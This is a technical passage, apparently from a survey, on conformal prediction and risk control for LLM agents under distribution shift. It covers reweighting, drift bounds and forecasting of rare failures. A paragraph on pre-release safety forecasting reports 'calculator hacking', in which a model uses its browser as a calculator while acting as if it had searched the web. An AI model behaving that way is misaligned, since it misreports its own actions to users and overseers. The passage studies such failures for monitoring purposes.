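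A bound on the share of affected runs is more plausible. If the developer moves the search threshold from 0.30 to 0.32, only runs with a running score between those values at some step can change. If 2% of runs have such a score, coverage at a fixed acceptance threshold can fall by at most two percentage points. She can estimate the 2% from runs she already has, but only for a change in the threshold, not for a new model.

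### Reweighting runs from the old agent

Prinster and colleagues use old runs to decide how far a new policy may depart from an old one. They assume that the old policy, $\pi_0$, is known to be safe enough. For a new policy $\pi_1$, they cap the ratio of new to old probability at $\beta$ and rescale:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\bigl(\pi_1(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr).$$

Suppose that for a certain complaint the old agent asks for a photo 70% of the time, refunds at once 20% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The new agent's rates are 20%, 70% and 10%. With $\beta = 1.5$, the capped values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 33%, 50% and 17%. Raising $\beta$ moves the policy from nearly the old agent to the new one. The method starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it while the estimated risk stays within the target. It estimates the risk by giving more weight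 to old cases that the candidate policy makes more likely, as weighted conformal prediction does.

The guarantee allows a small excess over the target, the size of which depends on how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one calibration case were replaced. It requires stable requests and known action probabilities. Exact weights require too much computation over several rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

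In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem modelled on designing biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept violations near the chosen level. It sometimes found better sequences than the uncontrolled model, but only when the permitted violation rate was above 60%, which is far too high for refunds. In a separate experiment on choosing training data, the method held violations to a 20% target on three datasets.

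These experiments treat each proposal as a single action. In an agent run, earlier actions determine the situations the agent meets later, so the contexts at later steps are not stable when the policy changes. The developer has to treat the whole run as one action. If only the policy changes, the request and environment parts cancel, and the weight of a run is

$$\frac{P_1(\tau)}{P_0(\tau)} = \prod_{j} \frac{\pi_1(A_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_0(A_j \mid h_j)},$$

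where the product includes the final message. This is convenient because the developer needn't know how the tools and customers behave. But the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a run of 20 steps, the run's weight is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38. After 40 steps it's about 1,470.

The method has to reserve weight for the next run, and it uses the largest weight that run could have. With 200 calibration runs whose weights average 1 and a maximum weight of 38, the reserved share is $38/238$, or 16%, so the developer can't meet a 10% target even if none of her 200 runs failed. To meet it, she needs about 345 runs without a failure if each run has 20 steps, and about 13,000 if each has 40.

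Weights as high as 38 may be rare, but ordinary weights also become uneven. Suppose the old agent chooses equally often between two actions at each step, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Then 1,000 reweighted runs are about as informative as 456 equally weighted ones after 20 steps, and about as informative as 20 after 100 steps. If the new agent instead chooses one action 80% of the time, they are only about as informative as two after 20 steps. To keep the weight of every 20-step run below 2, each step's ratio would have to stay below about 1.035, so the new agent could hardly differ from the old.

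The other assumptions also suit language-model agents poorly. A developer who runs someone else's model through a paid service may not receive the probabilities of everything it writes. If the old agent always chose its most likely action, or lacked a tool that the new one uses, some ratios are infinite. Prinster and colleagues also produce the capped policy by drawing candidates and discarding some of them. With whole runs, the agent would have to finish each run before it could be discarded. That works in a simulator, but discarding a real run doesn't undo actions such as sending money.

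### Replacing the model under an old threshold

Replacing the model changes every policy term in the formula, usually by far more than a factor of 1.2. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* gives some evidence of how this can affect a fixed threshold. It uses 4,989 runs from ten coding agents attempting the same 500 software tasks. A predictor monitors each run and stops the run once the predictor's confidence in either success or failure reaches 95%. The audit trains the predictor on nine agents, applies it to the tenth, and compares its average confidence at those stops with how often it was right.

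Predictions of success transferred well on average, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. For predictions of failure the gap was 10.6 points, but it falls to about 4 points without 25 wrong predictions about Gemini 3 Pro, whose runs were all recorded as successful.

GPT-5 mini was a clear exception. The predictor stopped 235 of its runs as successes with an average confidence of about 97%, but only 78% of them succeeded. Part of the error arose because this agent's overall success rate differed from the others'. Correcting for that difference still left a gap of 14 points, and the correction used the true results, which wouldn't be available in advance.

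For each of the 45 pairs of agents, the audit then trained one predictor on the other eight agents and applied it to both agents in the pair. This removes differences due to retraining. The typical difference in calibration between the two agents was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure, below the five points that the audit had set in advance as evidence of a widespread problem. Two errors persisted. They were about 14 points for GPT-5 mini's predicted successes and 11 points for Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures. Both errors stayed in the same direction when the audit changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold.

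Results on a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, didn't show whether these errors come from the agents. The predictor never reached 95% confidence in success for GPT-5 mini there, so there were no such predictions to check. It predicted failure 45 times for Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap was estimated at between −11 and +26 points.

The predictor's confidence isn't a conformal threshold, so these gaps don't directly measure lost coverage. They do suggest that if a developer replaces the model and keeps her old threshold, it will often be roughly right but occasionally very wrong, and that she can't tell which from good average results for other agents. To find out, she needs labelled runs from the new agent. She would quickly notice an error as large as GPT-5 mini's, since among 50 predicted successes she would expect one or two failures and find about eleven.

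If the new model fails on fewer than 8% of all runs, it meets an 8% target at any threshold, and she may not need the old scores. But she has to establish that failure rate on the new model's own runs, with requests and tools like those in deployment.

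## How far the guarantee weakens when deployment differs

Deployment runs never match calibration runs exactly, so a developer needs to know how much a given mismatch weakens the guarantee. The basic answer uses the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration and deployment runs.

### The total variation bound

Suppose the calibration runs are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and the next run is an independent draw from another distribution $Q$. Once the developer has her calibration runs, the threshold $\hat q$ is a fixed number, so "the next run scores at or below $\hat q$" is a single event. Its probability under $Q$ can be lower than under $P$ by at most the total variation distance, so

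$$Q(S \le \hat q) \ge P(S \le \hat q) - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

We now average both sides over all the calibration sets she might have drawn. The average of $P(S \le \hat q)$ is the coverage without shift, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage in deployment is therefore at least $1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. The same reasoning applies to the event that a run is accepted but failed, so the expected accepted-run loss is at most $\alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

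For the refund agent, lower coverage mainly means people have to read more runs, while a higher loss on accepted runs means more wrong refunds reach customers.

In the earlier Christmas example, the share of disputes rose from 10% to 40%. If the record always shows whether a case is a dispute or a refund, the total variation distance is 0.3, and coverage could fall from 90% to as low as 60%. It fell to 75%, but would have fallen to 60% if the threshold had covered every refund and no dispute, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the scores.

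A shift can also raise coverage. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that with continuous scores and no shift, coverage is at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. A shift can raise coverage above this bound by at most the same total variation distance. The developer can't tell from the distance alone whether coverage will rise or fall.

### Giving recent runs more weight

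The simple bound assumes that all calibration runs come from one distribution, but a developer's logs may cover months of gradual change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that allows for this and makes no assumption about how the runs depend on one another. The developer gives each calibration run a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, and gives a weight of 1 to an infinite score that stands in for the next run. The threshold is the smallest score at which runs up to that score carry a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. If $Z$ is the whole sequence of runs and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with run $i$ and the next run swapped, then

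$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \, \mathrm{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

To see why, imagine choosing one of the $n+1$ runs at random according to the weights. By construction, its score exceeds the weighted threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. The next run's score would exceed the threshold with the same probability if swapping the two runs changed nothing, and the distances measure how much the swap can change that probability.

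If the runs are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage. If the runs are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between run $i$ and the deployment run. When all calibration runs share a distribution, the factor of two makes this bound looser than the simple one.

The bound on lost coverage depends only on the effect of swapping a calibration run with the next run, so it can be small even when the sequence as a whole is far from exchangeable. Suppose odd-numbered and even-numbered runs have distributions 0.02 apart. With a long enough log, a statistician could detect the alternation almost with certainty. Yet the bound is only two percentage points, because half the calibration runs have the same distribution as the next run and the other half have a distribution close to it.

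When the distribution changes gradually, a natural choice is to give the newest run a weight of 0.99, the one before it $0.99^2$, and so on. These weights give a long log an effective sample size of about 200. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per run, coverage falls by at most two points. After a sudden change, coverage falls by at most 37 points once the developer has collected 100 new runs, and by at most five points after 300. Replacing 0.99 with 0.95 would lower the bound after 100 runs to 0.6 points, but it would also reduce the effective sample size to about 39.

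Barber and colleagues tested weights of this kind on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of values against a target of 90%, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data into random order, the figures were 89.9% and 90.8%. The method received the true value after every prediction, so it always had recent data. But a released agent's calibration data ages unless someone keeps labelling new runs.

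*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) starts from the same bound to control losses. No choice of weights helps if the next run comes from a distribution unlike that of any calibration run. Barber and colleagues point out that no other method can guarantee coverage in that case without further assumptions.

### Only the scores and labels have to match

The total variation distance between complete runs is often close to 1, which makes the bound useless. But an accept-or-reject threshold depends on much less than the complete run. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that a shift of any kind affects coverage only through the distributions of the calibration and test scores. For the accepted-run loss, the relevant distribution is the joint distribution of the run score $S$ and the failure label $F$. Reducing a run to these two values can't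 increase the distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{S,F}, Q_{S,F}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

Suppose the developer's staff write the calibration requests in English and customers write theirs in Spanish. The language always shows which set a run came from, so the distance between complete runs is 1. But if the agent works equally well in both languages and the scores for each label have the same distribution, the distance between the score-and-label pairs is zero and the guarantee holds in full.

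The calibration and deployment score distributions don't have to match everywhere for coverage to hold. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that the loss of coverage is the difference between the two cumulative distributions at the threshold, whereas total variation distance ignores where the distributions differ. For example, if runs already above the threshold become riskier, their scores change but the same runs pass.

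Without labels, the developer can compare scores before and after release, but not pairs of scores and outcomes. Suppose 80% of runs are accepted both before and after release, with identical histograms of scores. Before release, 5% of accepted runs fail, for an accepted-run loss of 4%. Then the shop changes its refund policy without updating the help pages, and 15% of accepted runs fail. The loss is now 12%, above an 8% target. Because the scores haven't changed, someone has to check deployment runs to discover the increase.

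### Weighted conformal prediction

If the developer knows how the mix of requests has changed, she can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration run by a ratio $w(x)$, which measures how many times as likely its inputs are in deployment as in calibration. For the refund agent, the simplest choice of inputs is the customer's request. If the next request is $x$, calibration run $i$ receives the share

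$$\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total weight, and an infinite score receives the share $w(x)/\bigl(\sum_j w(X_j) + w(x)\bigr)$. The developer then finds the threshold by adding up the weights from the smallest score, as before. Unlike the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues, these depend on the content of each run.

In the Christmas example, the ratio is $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$ for refunds and $0.4/0.1 = 4$ for disputes. With 180 refunds and 20 disputes in the calibration set, the weights add up to 200, and disputes make up 40% of the total, as they will in deployment. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here $200^2/400 = 100$. After the correction, the developer has about half the information that 200 equally weighted runs would provide.

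The method restores the full $1-\alpha$ coverage if the distribution of outcomes given inputs is unchanged and every input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in calibration. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states the same conditions and adds that the ratio must be known. A new model or a faulty refund tool changes the outcomes for the same request, so weights based on requests can't correct for it. If no calibration request could have involved a foreign currency, the ratio for such requests is infinite, and there are no runs to give more weight to.

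The developer can relax the condition on outcomes by treating more of the record as inputs. If she includes every action and tool output, the only remaining outcome is whether the run failed. A tool that returns errors more often then counts as a change in the inputs, provided the calibration runs include some errors. But ratios for whole records can be extremely uneven, as policy ratios over long runs are, and deployment is more likely to contain records unlike any in the calibration set.

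When the ratio is unknown, Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of coming from deployment, its weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. The deployment runs don't need to be labeled as failures or successes. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of airfoils, resampling the test data to create a shift. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to 82.2% against a 90% target. The true weights raised it to 90.8% and the learned weights to 91.0%, although coverage varied more between trials. Ordinary conformal prediction without a shift varied just as much when its calibration data was cut to the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

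Poorly estimated weights can reduce coverage even when deployment hasn't changed, whereas the fixed weights of Barber and colleagues don't reduce it in that case. The calibration runs may also have drifted while the developer collected them. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that coverage still holds approximately if the calibration runs have similar distributions and the weights are close to the correct ratio for each run.

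Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same approach to label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For agents, this would mean failures become more common without changing in kind. If a threshold accepts 40% of failed runs and the failure rate rises from 20% to 30%, the accepted-run loss rises from 8% to 12%. The developer can correct for this if she knows the new failure rate, which again usually requires labels.

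### A robot whose movements change

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested learned weights on recordings of a robot arm. They used a fixed model that predicts what the robot's camera will show next from recent frames and the arm's movement. The score was the prediction error for a single step. Larger movements tended to produce larger errors, with a correlation of 0.80.

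The experiment used 192 recorded steps from 15 episodes. To create a shift, the researchers drew calibration steps mostly from small movements and deployment steps mostly from large ones. They ran 50 trials at each strength of shift, each with 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. The results below are averages at a 90% target.

| Total variation distance | Ordinary coverage | Coverage with learned weights | Effective sample size |
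|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.246 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.464 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.637 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

For the strongest shift, the simple bound guarantees only $90\% - 63.7\% = 26.3\%$ coverage. Actual coverage fell to 55.0%, well above that minimum. The same kind of bound covers errors in the weights. Weights that are slightly wrong for the real deployment distribution are exactly correct for a slightly different one, so coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. Here that distance was 0.9%, so the guaranteed coverage is 89.1%.

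Developers often cap large weights so that a few runs don't dominate. When Mittal and Gupta capped them at five under the strongest shift, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8%. The cap made the weights correct for a distribution 18.7% away from the real one.

The experiment isolates the problem of estimating weights, since the other conditions hold by design. Calibration and deployment use the same 192 recorded steps, so the outcome for each step can't change and no deployment step is new. The classifier also had the right mathematical form and used the same feature that Mittal and Gupta used to create the shift. In practice, a developer wouldn't know the distance between her weighted distribution and the real one. Mittal and Gupta also derive a bound from the classifier's own prediction loss, which is easier to estimate, but in this favourable case it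 guaranteed only 66.5%. They studied one-step predictions under an artificial shift, and they say that coverage of whole trajectories requires additional data or methods.

### Assuming a largest shift

A developer who can't estimate the ratio can instead assume a limit on how much deployment will differ from calibration. If she assumes a total variation distance of at most 0.04, she can meet an 8% accepted-run loss target by calibrating for 4%. With 199 calibration runs, she can then accept at most seven failed runs instead of 15. If the assumed distance is 0.08 or more, she can't accept any runs with this approach.

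For small targets, limiting the ratio between a run's probability in deployment and in calibration is often more practical than limiting the total variation distance. If no kind of run is more than twice as likely in deployment, the probability of any event at most doubles, so calibrating for half the target is enough. A 1% target then requires calibration at 0.5%, whereas a total variation distance of 0.01 could add a full percentage point by itself.

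Barber and colleagues describe work by Cauchois and colleagues that assumes a limit on the f-divergence between the calibration and deployment distributions. F-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and they include total variation distance. Methods that assume such a limit protect against every shift within it, so they are stricter than necessary for most of those shifts. The developer has to set the limit from judgement or other data, since calibration runs from before release can't show how large the shift will be.

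### Adjusting the threshold as runs arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the size of the shift. It changes the error level after each result. Let $\alpha_t$ be the level used for run $t$, let $e_t$ be 1 if that run's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let $\gamma$ be a small step size. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

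After an error, the next level is lower and the threshold looser. After a success, the level rises slightly. Adding up the updates over $T$ runs gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so there are no errors and the level rises again. Above 1, every run counts as an error, so the level falls. The average error rate over $T$ runs is therefore within about $1/(\gamma T)$ of the target for any sequence of runs. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this bound is ten percentage points after 1,000 runs and one point after 10,000.

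This controls the long-run average error rate but guarantees nothing about the next run. A 10% error rate could mean errors on every run during outages and none at other times. A rule that used an infinite threshold for nine runs and rejected the tenth, regardless of the scores, would also hit the target exactly.

Using the method on an agent's run scores can make matters worse. Suppose a search tool deteriorates and run scores rise. More runs then exceed the threshold, and the update loosens it until 90% of runs pass again, even though a person should be reading more of them. The developer could avoid this by adjusting the threshold in response to accepted failures instead, but she would need labels for accepted runs, which nobody normally checks.

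### ToolChain-CRC's drift theorem

Opoku and Banahene combine weights and a limit on the shift in a theorem written for agents. They turn each run into a list of numbers, $z_i$, that summarises its request, retrieved evidence, tool calls and final response. Calibration runs that resemble current ones receive more weight:

$$w_i(t) = \frac{\exp\{-d(z_i, z_t)/h\}}{\sum_k \exp\{-d(z_k, z_t)/h\}},$$

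where $z_t$ describes the current run or a window of recent runs, $d$ is a distance, and $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. These weights measure similarity and aren't estimates of a probability ratio, so the guarantee for weighted conformal prediction doesn't apply to them.

The developer chooses a threshold from $m$ candidates, requiring the weighted average loss to be at most $\alpha - \epsilon_t$, where

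$$\epsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{2 n_{\text{eff}}(t)}}$$

and $n_{\text{eff}}(t)$ is the effective sample size. The theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample, the expected accepted-run loss in deployment is at most

$$\alpha + L\, W_1(P_t, P_{w,t}).$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness constant $L$ limits how much the expected loss can change per unit of that distance.

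With 100 candidate thresholds, $\delta = 5\%$ and an effective sample size of 321, the sample-size correction $\epsilon_t$ is about 0.109. This exceeds an 8% target, so the allowance is negative and no threshold qualifies, even one that rejects every run. The effective sample size has to reach about 594 before the allowance rises to zero.

The proof also requires more than exchangeability, because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Exchangeable losses may not be independent. In the earlier example with the outdated policy page, the average failure rate in a large sample will be near 5% or 25%, and collecting more runs won't bring it closer to the overall expectation of 15%. The exact guarantee in Theorem 1 allows this kind of dependence because it averages over both possibilities. The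 drift theorem requires independent runs, or at least losses that are independent given the weights, but its statement doesn't list this assumption.

The smoothness assumption is harder to defend because the loss jumps at the acceptance threshold. If the threshold is 0.30, a failed run that scores 0.299 has a loss of 1, while a nearly identical failed run that scores 0.301 has a loss of 0. Small changes in many runs can therefore change the average loss a lot. Mittal and Gupta derive a bound for thresholds when the score is smooth and the calibration scores don't bunch up near the threshold, with a penalty that grows with the square root of the distance. If the score changes by at most one unit per unit of distance and has a density of at most 1 near the threshold, a distance of 0.01 can weaken the guarantee by up to 20 percentage points, whereas a linear bound with $L = 1$ would allow only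 one.

They also construct pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero while their total variation distance stays the same. The two distributions in each pair assign different probabilities to very narrow neighbouring regions, so probability only has to move a short way to turn one into the other. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't imply that the bound from the start of the section is small.

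### Can old runs supply the constant?

Opoku and Banahene propose estimating $L$ from earlier runs. For pairs of runs, they divide the difference in failure labels by the distance between the runs, then take the 90th or 95th percentile of these ratios. A true smoothness constant has to hold for every pair, but a percentile leaves out the steepest changes.

With pass-or-fail labels, the estimate can also fall to zero. If 5% of runs fail, only $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of pairs have different labels. The other pairs have a slope of zero, so the 90th percentile slope is zero, and so is the estimated effect of drift, however far the new runs are from the old ones.

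Calibration runs alone cannot bound the risk in a new regime, however the percentile is refined. Suppose every calibration refund was below €100 and failures were equally rare at all those amounts, so the estimated slope of risk against refund amount is close to zero. If the payment tool requires a manager's code above €500 and the agent has none, every larger refund fails. To rule this out, the developer has to assume that risk changes no faster above €100 than below it, and she has no data above €100 to support that.

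The distance in the formula is also an estimate. Opoku and Banahene suggest replacing the Wasserstein distance with the distance between the average representation of current runs and the weighted average for calibration runs. This distance is never larger than the Wasserstein distance and can be much smaller. For example, if half the requests become simpler and half become more complicated, the average may stay the same.

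Opoku and Banahene call the result approximate and say that no method can certify the same risk after drift without some assumption connecting old runs to new ones. They treat the estimated margin as a warning score, which seems the right way to use it, although the estimate can be too low or too high.

### What the experiments found

The experiments compare a threshold on the final-answer score, a fixed threshold on the whole-trajectory score, and the full method with weights and the sample-size correction. In each case, the later tasks had worse retrieval, and some also had less reliable tools. The target loss on accepted runs was 0.08, and these were the losses after the shift.

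| Experiment | Final-answer rule | Fixed trajectory rule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 0.104 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Simulated retrieval and tool use | 0.104 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Retrieval from public passages | 0.317 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Live benchmark | 0.355 | 0.229 | 0.055 |

The first four experiments are good evidence for scoring the whole run, but they provide little evidence about whether correcting for drift helps, because the fixed trajectory rule already met the target. A fixed threshold can still work after a shift if the score reflects the new problems. For example, when retrieval gets worse, run scores rise and the threshold stops more runs. Repeating the two simulations with 20 random seeds gave similar results. In a separate test of the method's parts, adding weights to the fixed rule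 reduced the loss from 0.004 to 0.003, and the sample-size correction reduced it to 0.002. The share of runs stopped rose from 87.0% to 90.4%.

Among the benchmarks in the table, the fixed trajectory rule missed the target only on the live one. Its loss there was 0.229, nearly three times the limit of 0.08, while a rule based on retrieval alone had a loss of 0.145. Apart from sampling error, the total variation bound implies that the joint distribution of scores and labels shifted by at least about 0.15.

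The full method met the target with a loss of 0.055, but it stopped 86.4% of runs. If 0.055 is the accepted-run loss as defined, about 40% of the runs it accepted failed, since $0.055/0.136$ is about 0.40. On the same reading, about 81% of the runs accepted by the final-answer rule failed, and that rule stopped 56.4% of runs. Retrieval failed on 91.4% of the tasks, so stopping 86.4% of runs at random would have left a loss of at least 0.124. The score clearly helped to pick out better runs, but a fair test of the weighting would compare it with a fixed threshold that stops the same share of runs.

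Opoku and Banahene also checked the drift margin, which adds the estimated effect of drift to the sample-size correction. This time they estimated the slope from failure rates in windows of 60 runs, which avoids the problem with pass-or-fail pairs, and got a slope of 0.246 at the 90th percentile. After the shift, the median margin was 0.675, while the observed loss was 0.003. By then the method was stopping 97.7% of runs, so the loss couldn't have exceeded 0.023 even if every accepted run had failed. Without labels or a theorem, the developer could have found that much tighter limit by counting accepted runs.

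The agent in the live benchmark retrieved real public passages but used scripted tools and no language-model service. Opoku and Banahene chose this design so that others could reproduce the results, and they name tests on production agents as the next step. Until then, the figures show how the method handles difficulties that its designers built into the tasks.

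## Failure modes, tools and requests missing from the calibration runs

A failure can be missing from the calibration runs because it is rare or because the calibration process could not have produced it, and the calibration record looks the same in both cases. Suppose no calibration run contains a refund in the wrong currency. More runs of the same kind will eventually include one if the agent just makes that mistake rarely, but not if the mistake is missing because every test customer paid in euros.

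### How much a clean record rules out

Take the rare failure first, and suppose that 300 independent runs from the deployment population contain no example of it. If it occurs with probability $p$ per run, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For $n$ runs,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

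because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 runs the bound is about 1%, so an agent that goes on to handle a million runs could produce up to 10,000 of these failures without contradicting its clean record. Getting the bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

The bound is weaker when runs are dependent. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and all attempts at a task succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 observations and the bound is 9.5%. The bound also covers only one failure type. If the developer names ten types in advance and wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, each bound rises to about 1.8%, assuming 300 independent runs.

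Exchangeability alone implies that the probability of 300 clean runs followed by a failure is at most 1/301, or 0.33%, because if exactly one of 301 runs fails, it is equally likely to be any of them. This probability is an average over all the records the developer might have collected, so it doesn't limit the failure rate given the clean record she has.

Rare failures in the same population don't break the conformal guarantee. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs will be missing from 199 calibration runs 82% of the time, but the bound on average loss already accounts for such failures. However, the accepted-run loss counts a wrong refund of €30 the same as a wrong payment of €10,000. A developer could measure the loss in euros instead. The largest possible loss then replaces the extra 1 in the conformal risk control formula. If that loss is €10,000, it adds €10,000/200 = €50 per run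 to the bound with 199 runs, so the method can't guarantee an average loss below €50 even if none of those runs loses money.

### Failure types that appeared once

The rule of three applies to a failure the developer has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance of seeing a type of failure nobody has named, based on how many types appeared only once. Suppose reviewers sort the failures in 1,000 runs into types, with at most one type per run, and 12 types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run has a new type of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

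It works because the runs are exchangeable. A run picked at random from the 1,000 has a 1.2% chance of being one of the 12 that show a failure type absent from the other 999. The last run in an exchangeable sequence is no different from a randomly chosen one, so the share of such runs, averaged over possible samples, equals the chance that run 1,000 shows a type missing from the first 999. The chance is slightly lower for run 1,001.

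Over the next 10,000 runs, the developer should expect about 120 with failure types that her calibration set lacks. Those runs could show 120 different types or the same type 120 times. The estimate is rough, because the count of 12 behind it could easily have been 8 or 16. It also depends on how finely the reviewers sort failures. If they treat every failure as its own type, the estimate becomes the overall failure rate, and if they use only two broad types, it will usually be zero.

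### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing but likely to appear once an agent has millions of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast these failures using the probability that each test query produces a bad behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. A query that got a harmless answer in testing might get a harmful one in 1 of 1,000 attempts.

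They measure this probability for a few hundred queries and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-4}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-3}$ among 1,000. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.56%, for 10,000 queries, and about 2% for 100,000.

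The main experiments tested whether language models would reveal dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. Forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

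For the refund agent, the developer would have to run each request many times in a copy of the shop's systems, which takes a lot of compute if every attempt has fifteen steps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one query with fewer samples. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers to represent the original. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time. Extending the method to whole agent runs would be hard because the weights multiply from step to step.

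Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they ensure this in their experiments by drawing both from one pool. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI later compared forecasts with what happened after real releases. They took conversations from an earlier version of ChatGPT, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies showing a given misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

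Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well on average as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed, beating the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

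The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten new types. Under these assumptions, they could be confident of finding a type only if it was frequent enough to appear about 20 times on average, a rate of about 0.003%. They point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

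### A payment tool added after calibration

Now suppose the shop adds a tool that pays refunds by bank transfer, for customers whose card has expired. In all the calibration runs, refunds went to cards. The developer wants to know how often transfers will fail, so she looks for calibration runs that resemble the new ones and gives them more weight.

No choice of weights can answer her question. Imagine two shops with identical calibration runs. In one shop the transfer tool always pays the right account, and in the other it never does. Any number she computes from the calibration runs, with or without weights, comes out the same in both. But the true failure rate is 0% in one shop and 100% in the other, so her estimate must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. (In weighted conformal prediction the same problem appears as an infinite probability ratio.)

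The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. With no transfers on record, the upper bound on their failure rate is 100%, however many card refunds succeeded. Three transfers without a failure would lower it to 63%. The agent's stated confidence can't replace the missing data either because, as Lin and colleagues note, tools and environments add uncertainty that can't be estimated by examining the model alone. It may be sensible for her to assume that transfers fail about as often as card payments, but her evidence for that has to come from outside the calibration runs.

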